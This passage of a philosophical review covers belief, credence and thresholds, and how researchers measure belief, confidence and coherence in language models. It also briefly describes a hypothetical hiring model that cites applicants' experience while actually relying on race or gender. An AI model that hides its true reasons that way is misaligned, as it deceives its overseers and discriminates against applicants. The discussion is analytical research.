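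Pettigrew noted that Joyce's argument can fail if we score a person's beliefs along with her credences. In his example from *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?*, the threshold for belief is 0.6, a true belief earns 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6. Someone has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.5 in its negation. The nearest coherent credences, 0.55 and 0.45, have a slightly better Brier score whether or not the proposition is true. But 0.55 is below the threshold, so she would have to give up her belief in the proposition. If the proposition is true, she would lose the reward of 0.4 and improve her Brier score by only 0.005. Pettigrew finds that no other credences, together with the beliefs they require, would be sure to do better than hers. Joyce's argument still works for someone who thinks "belief" is just a name for high credence.

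### Saving effort

The most common defence of outright belief is that people can't manage without it. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a person with only credences would need some way to spread her confidence over all of them. Julia Staffel, who studies how beliefs simplify reasoning, notes that a person who relies on an outright belief rules out the possibility that it is false. Someone choosing between two routes to work may weigh the chance of heavy traffic on each, but she assumes that the bridge is still standing. Buchak reports a similar view from Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, in which beliefs help to set up a decision and the person can then use credences to reason about what remains.

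Huang (2022), in *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations*, tested whether a threshold is a good shortcut when time is short. Her simulated doctors each had to identify which of 5 to 15 diseases had infected a group of one to five patients. The patients' risk of death rose with each time step, for up to 100 steps. At each step the doctors received a test result, simulated by a biased coin toss, and updated their credences. Each doctor began treatment once they formed an outright belief about the disease. The right treatment improved the patients' chances of survival and the wrong one reduced them, so a good doctor had to be quick and accurate.

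Huang compared doctors who considered every disease with doctors who considered only about four of the likeliest. Some doctors always acted at a credence of 0.9, while others became more careful when there were more patients, either by raising the threshold or by considering more diseases. She ran 3,000 trials for each type of doctor at each number of diseases. Four of the five types scored about equally well on average, but considering every disease was slightly better when there were few diseases, and considering only the likeliest was much better when there were many. Raising the threshold for larger groups worked badly in difficult cases, because the doctors often took too long to reach a diagnosis.

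The fifth type of doctor considered only a few diseases and acted only when certain. They did worst in every setting and failed to reach a diagnosis in 75 per cent of their trials. The design put them at a disadvantage, since coin tosses rarely rule anything out completely. Huang concludes that a good strategy would have to adapt to the stakes and the difficulty of the problem, and might then be too complicated to save much effort. Staffel similarly worries about the work of keeping credences and beliefs in line while switching between them.

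The simulation compares different ways of forming beliefs, so it can't show that doctors need beliefs. A doctor with only credences could compare, at each step, the patients' expected survival if she treated them now and if she waited. The simulation also didn't model the effort of storing credences and calculating with them, which is the main reason to think that people need a shortcut. Even if people do need one, a defender of Jeffrey's view can accept that. On that view, beliefs are a convenience for people with limited minds, like rounding to the nearest dollar, and the standards of rationality still apply to the credences behind them.

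### Saying things flatly

Suppose a scientist, Marie, knows that an event has a 0.999 chance of happening. When her assistant asks whether it will happen, she says it probably will, though there is a one in a thousand chance that it won't. The event doesn't happen. Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, argues that Marie made no mistake, whereas anyone who believed outright that it would happen was mistaken. So a high credence is not the same as a belief. Ross and Schroeder, and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, had already given versions of this argument.

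A defender of the credence-only view can agree, and recommend that everybody answer as Marie did. But authors who put "probably" in front of all 300 of their claims would help readers little, and people often have to say yes or no. Some philosophers have therefore looked for a rule about when to accept or assert a claim. Buchak describes how Kaplan and Patrick Maher both judged the ordinary notion of belief incoherent and replaced it with something that serves many of the same purposes. Maher holds that it is rational to accept a proposition when doing so has the highest expected value for someone who wants to know the truth. This rule uses credences and goals but no separate standard for belief.

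The preface paradox then reappears as a question about what the author should print. If each of the 300 claims is worth asserting, and so is the admission that the book contains a mistake, the author will publish 301 statements that cannot all be true. A defender of the credence-only view can say that the author made 301 sensible decisions, but the book is still inconsistent.

### Blame and statistical evidence

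Buchak's argument concerns ideal reasoners as well as limited ones. She begins with a case well known to lawyers, in which a bus hits a woman's car at night. The woman can prove only that the bus was blue and that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 per cent of the city's blue buses. Most courts would not find the company liable on that evidence. In a second case, two companies each run half of the green buses, and a witness who is right 75 per cent of the time names one of them as the owner of the bus. Buchak thinks it is reasonable to believe the accusation in the second case but not in the first, even though the rational credence is higher in the first (0.8) than in the second (0.75).

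In another example, somebody steals a phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. If men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones, the owner should have a credence of about 0.91 that Jake took it. If men and women are equally likely to steal, but a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time saw Jake take it, her credence should be 0.9. She can reasonably believe that Jake is the thief only in the case with the witness.

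Credences based on statistics can be at least as stable as those based on a witness's report, contrary to what Leitgeb's stability theory might suggest. Buchak shows this by adding to each bus case an independent witness, also right 75 per cent of the time, who contradicts the original evidence. The credence that the Blue Bus Company is guilty falls from 0.8 to 0.57, while the credence that the Green Bus Company is guilty falls from 0.75 to 0.5. She suggests that the difference between the two kinds of evidence instead lies in causes. Jake's guilt could cause a witness to report him, but it could not cause him to be a man, and credences alone generally don't distinguish causes from mere correlations.

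Blame seems to depend on belief. Someone who is nearly certain that a person shoplifted a sweet blames them a little. Someone with a credence of only 0.2 that a person robbed a hungry orphan does not blame them at all. If blame were proportional to the expected seriousness of the offence, and robbing the orphan were a hundred times worse, the second person would get about twenty times as much blame as the first. Buchak concludes that whether to blame someone should depend on whether the blamer believes the accusation, and that the seriousness of the offence determines only how much to blame them.

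A defender of the credence-only view could reply that we must choose between blaming someone fully and not blaming them at all, and that blaming an innocent person is especially bad if the only evidence is statistical. A person might then reasonably withhold blame at a credence of 0.91 based only on statistics, but blame someone at a credence of 0.9 based on other evidence. Buchak answers that strong enough statistics would outweigh any finite badness, yet it would be wrong to blame someone on statistics alone even if 99.9 per cent of people like them were thieves.

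Buchak's answer works against a theory that settles every question by expected value, but less well against someone who accepts some absolute moral prohibitions. They could say that it is always wrong to blame people just for belonging to a group, much as it is wrong to convict them on illegally obtained evidence. This rule would depend on the kind of evidence, not on belief. Her cases show that an account of blame needs more than credences, but it is less clear that it needs outright belief.

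### Whether belief could be certainty

Buchak thinks that belief and credence respond to different features of the evidence. Worsnip (2016), in *Belief, Credence, and the Preface Paradox*, argues that separating the two attitudes doesn't help defenders of closure justify believing a long conjunction with a low probability. He needs only very weak assumptions about how a rational person's beliefs should relate to her credences. For example, if nobody should believe something she thinks is very probably false, that rules out believing that all 300 claims in the book are correct. This reasoning does not assume that high credence is enough for belief, or that belief is a kind of credence.

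Worsnip also holds that no unusual theory of evidence will solve the problem. A follower of Smith would have to reject the assumption itself. Worsnip says the only view that avoids the problem is that belief is credence 1, since a conjunction of certainties is also certain. He thinks this view is unsustainable. Huang's hesitant doctors illustrate one difficulty with acting only on certainties.

Weatherson argues that even credence 1 is not enough for belief. He adapts an example from Timothy Williamson, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it has landed heads twice, making each toss faster than the last so that even an endless series would finish in a finite time. Let *q* be the probability that every toss after the first lands tails. The probability that every toss lands tails, including the first, is then *q*/2. Weatherson assumes that an endless run of tails is equally probable wherever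 it begins, so *q* = *q*/2, which means that *q* is 0. A rational person therefore has credence 1 that some toss will land heads, and also that some toss after the first will.

Someone could have credence 1 that a coin will land heads on at least one toss after the first. Weatherson argues that she still doesn't believe this outright. If she did, she would take it for granted and see no difference between betting on it and betting that at least one toss, including the first, will land heads. But she should prefer the second bet, because it also wins if only the first toss lands heads. For Weatherson, to believe something is to be disposed to take it for granted when answering the questions one cares about, and no level of credence guarantees that.

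Weatherson acknowledges that the argument is controversial. A critic could deny that the two endless runs must be equally probable. A defender of the credence-only view could accept the probabilities and add a rule that ties go to the bet that does at least as well in every case and better in some, which would explain the preference without mentioning belief.

### What coherence asks of people

Giving up outright belief may not be possible if credences are themselves a kind of belief. Lennertz (2025) describes a view on which Amy's credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived is a belief that there is a 50 per cent probability that it has. Suppose a weather forecaster publishes 300 probabilities and believes that each is correct, but has found in every previous year that some were not. She has the same reason as Makinson's author to believe that at least one is wrong, so the preface paradox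 returns for beliefs about probability. To avoid this, a defender of the credence-only view has to say that a credence of 0.7 in rain guides how a person bets and plans but is not a belief that 0.7 is the correct number. Buchak allows for this, noting that people who think animals also have credences need not think that a credence represents anything in the world.

Coherence is also hard to check. Testing a claim against its negation takes one addition, but larger groups of claims can be related in complicated ways. Like the test for representability, checking coherence is at least as hard as checking consistency. For claims built up with "and", "or" and "not", checking coherence and checking consistency are both NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to verify but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. For coherence, the solution is a probability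 function that fits the credences. If any function fits *n* credences, there is one small enough to verify quickly, because it gives positive probability to at most *n* + 1 worlds.

A reader's comment on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* describes a way of hiding an incoherence. Suppose a bookmaker sells nineteen bets at $1 each, and each pays $20 if its own combination of conditions holds, such as "it rains, the train is late and the shop is open". If at least one of the combinations is bound to hold, buying all the bets costs $19 and returns at least $20, so the bookmaker is certain to lose money. With thousands of bets on hundreds of conditions, the bookmaker might have no practical way to find out whether he had made this mistake.

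So nobody with many opinions can expect to be perfectly coherent, any more than they can expect to be perfectly consistent. But incoherence comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.51 in a proposition and 0.51 in its negation, who would lose only two cents on a pair of dollar bets. The man waiting for his train would lose twenty cents on such a pair.

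## What in a language model could count as belief, credence and threshold?

The lottery and preface paradoxes matter for a language model only if something about it corresponds to outright belief, to credence and to the threshold that connects them. A bookmaker can learn how confident the man at the station is by offering him bets, but a language model has no money to lose, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that promising to pay it for accurate forecasts would have any effect. Researchers have proposed several candidates each for belief, credence and the threshold, and different candidates can give different results for the same model and claim.

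### Measuring confidence from answers

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. These probabilities are exact, but they are about words. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of Australia is", the 0.9 is a forecast of how the text will continue, whereas a credence is about whether Canberra is the capital.

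Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, connect the two by means of a question. They take the prompt "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent to *p*, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". They call this total *as*(*p*). The total for replies that dissent, such as "no" and "never", is *ds*(*p*). They then define the model's credence in *p* as

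*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

Suppose a model is asked whether the Danube flows through Vienna, and it gives a probability of 0.55 to "yes", 0.05 to other ways of agreeing, 0.15 to "no" and 0.25 to replies that avoid the question. Assent totals 0.6 and dissent 0.15, so the credence is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. The probability of "yes" alone is too low, because it ignores other ways of agreeing and treats evasive replies as doubt. A simpler method counts only "yes" and "no", which here gives 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79.

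Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies like "I am quite sure that *p*" when they calculate a model's credence in *p*. They want to ask whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence, which would be circular if those expressions had helped determine the credence. Their formula also doesn't force the credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1, since each comes from a separate question. They think this is right, because a believer's credences can be incoherent.

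The formula captures only what they call revealed belief. If a model could lie, the formula would measure what it was inclined to say, not what it believed. Honest answers raise another problem. If a woman with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain has to answer yes or no, she will say "yes" every time, not seven times out of ten. If a model likewise always gave the answer it was more confident in, its probability of assent would be close to 1, and so would the credence the formula assigned.

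A simpler method is to ask the model for a number. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well such numbers predict what models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result. Three of the sixteen prompts for each case asked how likely the claim was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision that depended on that likelihood, such as whether to screen the patient.

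They then tested whether a single number between 0 and 1 could account for all sixteen answers about each case. They estimated this number from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions for the less capable models were much worse. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the other fifteen answers combined.

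So a strong model's stated confidence is good evidence of how it will act, though it may not be calibrated, meaning that claims stated at 0.9 are true nine times in ten. The results also make the problem with the assent formula more serious. In weaker models, higher inferred confidence made a "yes" decision only somewhat more likely, while stronger models switched much more abruptly from "no" to "yes" at a certain level of confidence. If plain yes-or-no questions work the same way, the formula will give strong models credences near 0 or 1 for most claims, even when their stated probabilities show that they are unsure.

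Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the reply is a single word that the program draws at random according to the model's probabilities, a word's frequency only estimates its probability. When that probability is 0.9, a hundred samples will usually give a frequency between 0.84 and 0.96. If the program always takes the most probable word, that word's frequency is 1, whatever its probability.

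Frequencies are more informative when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the answer then depends on which line of reasoning it produced. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason five separate times about each of thirty cases in each area, and drew five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model that says "yes" in 60 of 100 conversations may therefore be combining conversations in which its confidence is 0.9 with others in which it is 0.2. The frequency describes the model as a whole, much as a poll describes a population, and may not match the confidence expressed in any one conversation. The preface paradox concerns one author's beliefs, and 300 answers from 300 separate conversations may not belong to a single believer.

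### Measuring confidence from activations

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations instead of its answers. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that uses only these numbers to predict something about the sentence, such as whether it is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to using a brain scan to work out whether a person believes a claim.

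In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on thousands of sentences, some true ("The city of Surat is located in India"), some false, and some about invented things ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). Each probe gives a sentence three probabilities that sum to 1, for "true", "false" and "neither". The researchers adjusted these probabilities to fit the correct labels on a separate set of sentences.

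After that adjustment, a probability of 0.9 for "true" means that about nine in ten sentences that produce similar activations are true. Someone who could see the activations but not the sentence could reasonably adopt that credence, but it doesn't follow that the model has it. Similarly, a doctor may learn from a blood test that a patient is probably ill when the patient has no idea. Dies and colleagues therefore describe their numbers as estimates of a model's support for a claim, not direct observations of a credence. The estimates also depend on the probe. Of the two alternative probes they tried, one broadly reproduced their main findings, while the other showed weaker links between the measurements and what the models did.

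A probe may also have detected something that usually goes with truth, such as whether a sentence sounds like an encyclopaedia entry. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it generally tracks the truth.
- **Coherence:** it respects the logical relations between claims.
- **Uniformity:** it represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
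- **Use:** the model uses it in working out what to say.

The conditions come in degrees, so a state can be more or less belief-like. A probe trained on correct labels is likely to be accurate, but that doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers can test this because, unlike brain scientists, they can change any activation and see whether the model's answers change. If a probe detects that a sentence is false, but changing the activations the probe reads makes no difference to the model's answers, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use.

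Herrmann and Levinstein argue for looking inside models partly because little could be learned from their behaviour. In 2024 they wrote that models did no long-term planning and had only limited ways of acting on the world. Smolin and Wilder weakened this point by predicting strong models' decisions quite well from a few of their answers. But a model's decisions and answers could fit together and still misrepresent its reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and justifies its recommendations by their experience when it is really relying on their race or gender.

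Some philosophers think that no such tests are needed, because a system trained to predict text cannot have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues accept a version of this view for models that have had no further training. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of such a model are defective only if they make its predictions worse. They think that later training that rewards truthful answers, which chatbots typically receive, could turn these states into beliefs. Replying to a related argument, Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they came to track the truth in the process. The comparison also raises a problem for Hofweber and colleagues, because the same reasoning applied to humans might seem to imply that our beliefs are defective only when they make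 us worse at reproducing.

### Assertions and Moore's paradox

The most obvious sign that a person believes something outright is that she asserts it, because assertion normally commits the speaker to believing what she says. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although it could be raining without the speaker believing it. She presents herself as believing that it is raining, then denies that she believes it. Makinson's author avoids this absurdity because he believes every claim in his book as well as the admission that one is false.

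Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether twelve models recognise the oddity of Moore's sentence. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and attributed three versions of each to a speaker called Robin. The versions added "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay" (a harmless sentence) or "but it isn't" (a contradiction). When asked whether what Robin said made sense, the models as a group accepted the harmless sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often. People rank the three in the same order.

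No model family accepted paraphrases more often than the original, so the models had not simply memorised a suspicious phrase. But when Robin was a pupil reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose on average by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. For the harmless sentence, the same change made a difference of only 6 and 15 points. The models' answers fit the fact that reading a line aloud doesn't commit a person to believing it.

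Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these verdicts by reasoning about what Robin believed. They had each model rate how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each of twelve situations. In one, Robin has good evidence for something but still cannot believe it, like a person who has read an engineers' report that a glass walkway is safe and still expects it to give way. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and had it rate how likely each situation was. The two sets of ratings should match, because a listener should consider only the situations in which a speaker would have said the sentence.

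The ratings for Moore's sentence matched in every situation in only four of the 24 combinations of model and setting. Many models rated Robin as unlikely to utter the sentence when she had the evidence but lacked the belief, and expected her just to deny the claim. Yet when told that she had uttered it, they treated this situation as a possible explanation. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. In their written reasoning, some models named Moore in more than 89 per cent of cases. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a fact about odd sentences, not a requirement on speakers. But they compared the two sets of ratings only for models, and people may not be perfectly consistent across the two tasks either.

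These results are about Robin's assertions. A model could understand that assertion expresses belief without any of its own assertions doing so, just as an actor can understand a promise he speaks on stage without making it himself. A chatbot that tells a user the side gate is closed and later tells her it has no beliefs has asserted both halves of Moore's sentence. Either its first statement didn't express a belief or its second was false, and a test about Robin can't show which.

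### Forced answers, verdicts and choices

Many tests avoid the vagueness of free text by making the model choose between "yes" and "no". This shows which answer the model favours, but it rules out suspending judgement, so it sets the threshold for "belief" at one half. In the three-horse race, if the horses are equally likely to win, a model that must answer should say that each horse will lose and that one will win. Those four answers cannot all be true, but each is the best available, so inconsistency among three or more forced answers is weak evidence of a defect.

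The probe that Dies and colleagues used allows for suspended judgement. They count a sentence as believed if "true" is the most probable of the three verdicts, as disbelieved if "false" is, and as undecided if "neither" is. But the probe learned "neither" from sentences about invented cities, drugs and words, so it may have learned to detect unfamiliar names. People can also suspend judgement about familiar things, such as whether a coin will land heads, and the researchers acknowledge that invented names don't cover every kind of suspended judgement. A probe's verdict can also conflict with the model's reply. In their main test of how models respond to challenges, they kept only pairs of sentences on which the probe's verdict and the model's first answer agreed.

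What a model's choice shows about its beliefs depends on what is at stake, so a choice that relies on a claim is not necessarily better evidence of belief than an answer. In one of Smolin and Wilder's prompts, the model must vote to eliminate a player called Jamie if there is at least a 5 per cent probability that Jamie is a werewolf. A vote against Jamie doesn't show that the model believes Jamie is a werewolf, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't show that a person believes it will rain. To infer a belief from a choice, an observer has to know what threshold the model is using.

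### Thresholds for answering and for acting

We can know the threshold if the test sets it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test instructions should ask a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the accuracy argument's scoring, with a reward *R* of 1 and a penalty *W* of *t*/(1 − *t*). The threshold *W*/(*R* + *W*) then equals *t*, so a model maximizes its expected score by following the instruction.

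The bound on inconsistent sets then gives the smallest number of answers that can conflict without breaking the rule. These numbers are one higher than those given earlier for the same thresholds, because the rule requires confidence above *t*, not just equal to it.

| Threshold in the instructions | Points lost for a mistake | Fewest answers that can conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
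| 0.75 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 21 |

Kalai and colleagues complain that most tests of language models use the scoring in the top row, where a wrong answer scores the same as admitting ignorance. A model does best on such a test by answering everything, however unsure it is. Suppose its confidence is 0.3 that a person was born in 1912 and 0.25 that it was 1913. Either year has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so giving 1912 on one occasion and 1913 on another lowers the model's expected score only slightly. But a man who says "1912, I suppose" because he has to answer doesn't believe it outright. If training on such tests has taught a model to guess, its plain answers are poor evidence of belief, and the contradictions between them don't raise the paradoxes.

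Setting a threshold is useful only if the model acts on it. Smolin and Wilder tested this by presenting the same decision in three ways. One prompt told the model to screen a patient for kidney disease if the probability of disease was at least 5 per cent. Another said that missing a sick patient was 19 times as bad as screening a healthy one. The last offered a bet that would gain 19 points if the patient was ill and lose one point otherwise. In all three cases, the threshold that gives the best expected result is 1/(19 + 1), or 5 per cent. They repeated the test with ratios of 9, 4 and 2, which correspond to thresholds of 10, 20 and about 33 per cent.

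They then estimated the threshold each model actually used, the confidence at which it chose to act half the time. Of the three models they use as examples, GPT-5.6 Terra, the most capable, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. The smaller Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B followed theirs less closely. The thresholds of weaker models also varied with the wording of the problem. These models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to take the same risk described in another way. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a person who dislikes risk might do the same. These differences between wordings had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

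An estimate of a model's threshold depends on how its confidence is measured. Suppose a model is told to act at 20 per cent but acts only when it states a probability of at least 30 per cent. It may be using the wrong threshold, or its stated probabilities may be higher than the confidence that guides its decisions. Smolin and Wilder's method assumes that stated probabilities match the model's underlying confidence on average, so it attributes the whole gap to the threshold. They suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that are not probabilities. In that case, it may be a mistake to look for an exact threshold.

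All the thresholds in the experiment were also at or below one third. A doctor who screens everyone with at least a 5 per cent chance of kidney disease doesn't believe that they all have it. The results therefore show that strong models can act on a given level of risk, but not at what level, if any, a model starts to treat a claim as true. To find out, researchers could adapt Hawthorne and Bovens's method by asking a model about lotteries of different sizes and allowing it to say "I don't know". This wouldn't work for a model that, like Nelkin, never concluded from the odds alone that a ticket would lose.

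### Do a model's beliefs survive its other beliefs?

Leitgeb's stability theory sets the threshold differently. It lets a person believe only what would survive any evidence consistent with her beliefs. Dies and colleagues turned the theory into a measurement for language models. They studied twelve models with openly available weights, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 73 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They tested the models on sentences about where cities are, which drugs treat which conditions, and what words mean.

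For each model and subject, the researchers used the probe to make a list of believed sentences and a longer list that also included the undecided ones. On the subject of cities, a typical model had about 630 believed sentences and 590 undecided ones. The researchers then paired every believed sentence *P* with every other sentence *x* on the longer list, wrote "Given *x*, *P*", and used a second probe to estimate the probability that this was true. A belief's stability is the fraction of its pairings in which this probability stays above the threshold. On Leitgeb's theory a belief is either stable or not, but this measure gives it a score between 0 and 1. In total, the researchers tested almost 30 million pairings.

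The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe assigned to any sentence it classed as believed. Because there are three possible verdicts, "true" can be the most probable even when its probability is just over one third. The thresholds for the 36 combinations of model and subject ranged from 0.357 to 0.557. Twenty were below 0.5, including all twelve for word definitions.

A threshold below one half cannot serve as the threshold in the paradoxes, because a claim and its negation could both pass it. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and the probabilities for a sentence are 0.45 for "true", 0.45 for "false" and 0.1 for "neither". The sentence's negation should then also have a 0.45 probability of being true. The Lockean thesis avoids the problem by placing *t* above one half. A low threshold also weakens the test of stability. With a threshold of 0.357, a belief survives a pairing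 in which the probe gives it 0.40 for "true" and 0.45 for "false", although Leitgeb requires beliefs to remain more probable than not. Dies and colleagues say that their threshold describes where a probe's verdicts fall and is not a standard for rational belief.

Beliefs about cities were the most stable. A typical model's average stability score was 0.88 on cities, 0.74 on word definitions and 0.71 on medicine. Larger models did not have consistently more stable beliefs than smaller ones. For a typical model, a sentence's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, so stability is not the same as high confidence. After the researchers controlled for probability, different models still tended to have unusually stable or fragile beliefs about the same sentences, though the correlations were modest, at around 0.2 to 0.3. This might reflect something the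 models have in common, but it might also come from the sentences or the probes, which were the same for all the models.

A second way of estimating the probabilities ranked the beliefs similarly but put most scores close to 1, so a score of 0.88 has no fixed meaning. Most pairings also join unrelated sentences. Learning that Surat is in India should not change anyone's confidence that Oslo is in Norway. If the estimate for Oslo still drops below the threshold, the extra words may have disturbed the activations. Or the probe may assign *x* some probability of being false, which would lower the estimate because the researchers' rules count "Given *x*, *P*" as neither true nor false when *x* is false. Leitgeb's theory is about evidence undermining a belief, and neither of these would be an example of that.

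To see whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability scores. They asked each model whether a sentence was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each challenge they recorded the probability of the model's original answer. In 30 of the 36 combinations, this probability moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The difference was small, typically 1 to 3 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval lay entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one.

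This is only indirect evidence that fragile beliefs give way under pressure. The measure counts movement in either direction, so it would include a model that became more confident after a challenge. The challenges also contained no evidence beyond the fact that someone had doubts, whereas a stable belief in Leitgeb's sense withstands evidence. Stability is also not always good. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable.

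## How coherent are the credences of language models?

If coherence is the only standard for credences, researchers can check whether a model meets it without knowing which of its answers are true, because the rules of probability concern only how credences relate to one another.

In simple tests, recent chatbots mostly avoid conflicting answers within one conversation, but their answers often conflict across conversations. If a chatbot gives a probability of 0.6 to a train being late and 0.6 to its being on time in the same conversation, its credences are incoherent within one context. If it gives 0.6 to a late train in one conversation and 0.3 in another, with the same information in both, each answer is acceptable alone, but they cannot both be its credence. Coherent credences can also be badly calibrated, as when a chatbot gives 0.99 to a late train and 0.01 to a punctual one every morning,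 but the train is late on only half of those mornings.

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported in 2024 that language models make incoherent probability judgements. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) say in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that the study covered only toy cases with two events. Researchers have since tested larger sets of related questions and calculated how far the answers are from being coherent.

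### The largest guaranteed profit

Anyone with incoherent credences will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this fact to measure how incoherent a model's credences are. They treated the model's probabilities as prices for bets and used linear programming to find the bets that guaranteed the largest profit. They limited the bets' potential payouts to a total of one dollar, because otherwise doubling every bet would double the profit.

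The man at the station, with his two credences of 0.6, would lose 20 cents on a pair of dollar bets, or 10 cents per dollar staked. His credences are also 0.1 away from coherence, because he could make them coherent by lowering each by 0.1, but not by less. The two numbers always match, so if the largest guaranteed profit is 0.1 per dollar staked, changing each credence by at most 0.1 is enough to make them all coherent.

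Andrews and Sarkar showed fifteen models the last sixty daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in certain ranges. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, with "large" meaning more than one standard deviation. There are fourteen ways to choose one, two or three of these ranges, and the researchers asked about each choice in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date from the second half of 2025.

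In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833. At these prices, a bettor could buy a bet on each movement, sell a bet on either happening, and keep about 1.1 cents per dollar staked whatever the stock did.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the fifteen. A bettor's guaranteed profit against it averaged 0.002, or a fifth of a cent per dollar, and rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of this. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, the average was 0.199. For a program that answered 0.5 to all fourteen questions, it would be 0.25, because a bettor could sell it a bet on each of the four ranges that pays 25 cents if it wins, collect 50 cents in total and pay out 25.

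The models' accuracy varied much less. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, with little room for a wider spread because daily returns are so hard to predict. Someone who knew only that returns roughly follow a bell curve would expect a score of about 0.205. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Differences in coherence were larger than sampling error could explain for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for accuracy.

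### Harder questions and stray remarks

Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B. In one, they showed it the returns of two stocks and added sixteen questions about both at once, such as how likely it was that stock A would fall sharply while stock B rose slightly. The average profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the average profit for this model in the basic test.

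Part of this increase might come simply from asking more questions. A bettor can ignore an extra question, so adding one can never reduce the measured incoherence. The researchers therefore compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were related. In the "linked" sets, four of the joint events together made up one simpler event. For example, if stock B has four possible outcomes, pairing each with a sharp fall in stock A covers every case in which A falls sharply. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint events never added up to a simpler one. The average profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets, or about 0.002 higher when the joint events concerned one stock on two different days. So the model's answers were less coherent when they had to satisfy an exact sum.

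The researchers also added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Some notes were irrelevant to the stock, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that the writer's phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The largest effects came from an expression of optimism and a remark that the writer knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent.

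An optimistic note might be weak evidence that the stock will rise, but even if the model took it that way, its fourteen answers should still have been coherent, because it saw the same note with every question. The gut feeling probably had its effect by pulling every answer towards 0.7, whatever the question. If a model would otherwise give 0.16 to a large fall and 0.84 to any other outcome, moving each answer a tenth of the way to 0.7 gives 0.214 and 0.826. These sum to 1.04, which guarantees a bettor a profit of 0.02, ten times the average profit from the model's answers without the note.

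Relevant information did not always make the model's answers more coherent either. Telling it how many of the sixty returns fell in each range helped, but telling it to count them itself and then adjust the proportions by judgement made its answers much less coherent, as did adding a real news headline about the company. People who ask chatbots for forecasts usually supply this kind of detail, so a test that leaves it out may make a model look more coherent than it is in ordinary use.

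### Separate conversations and a single one

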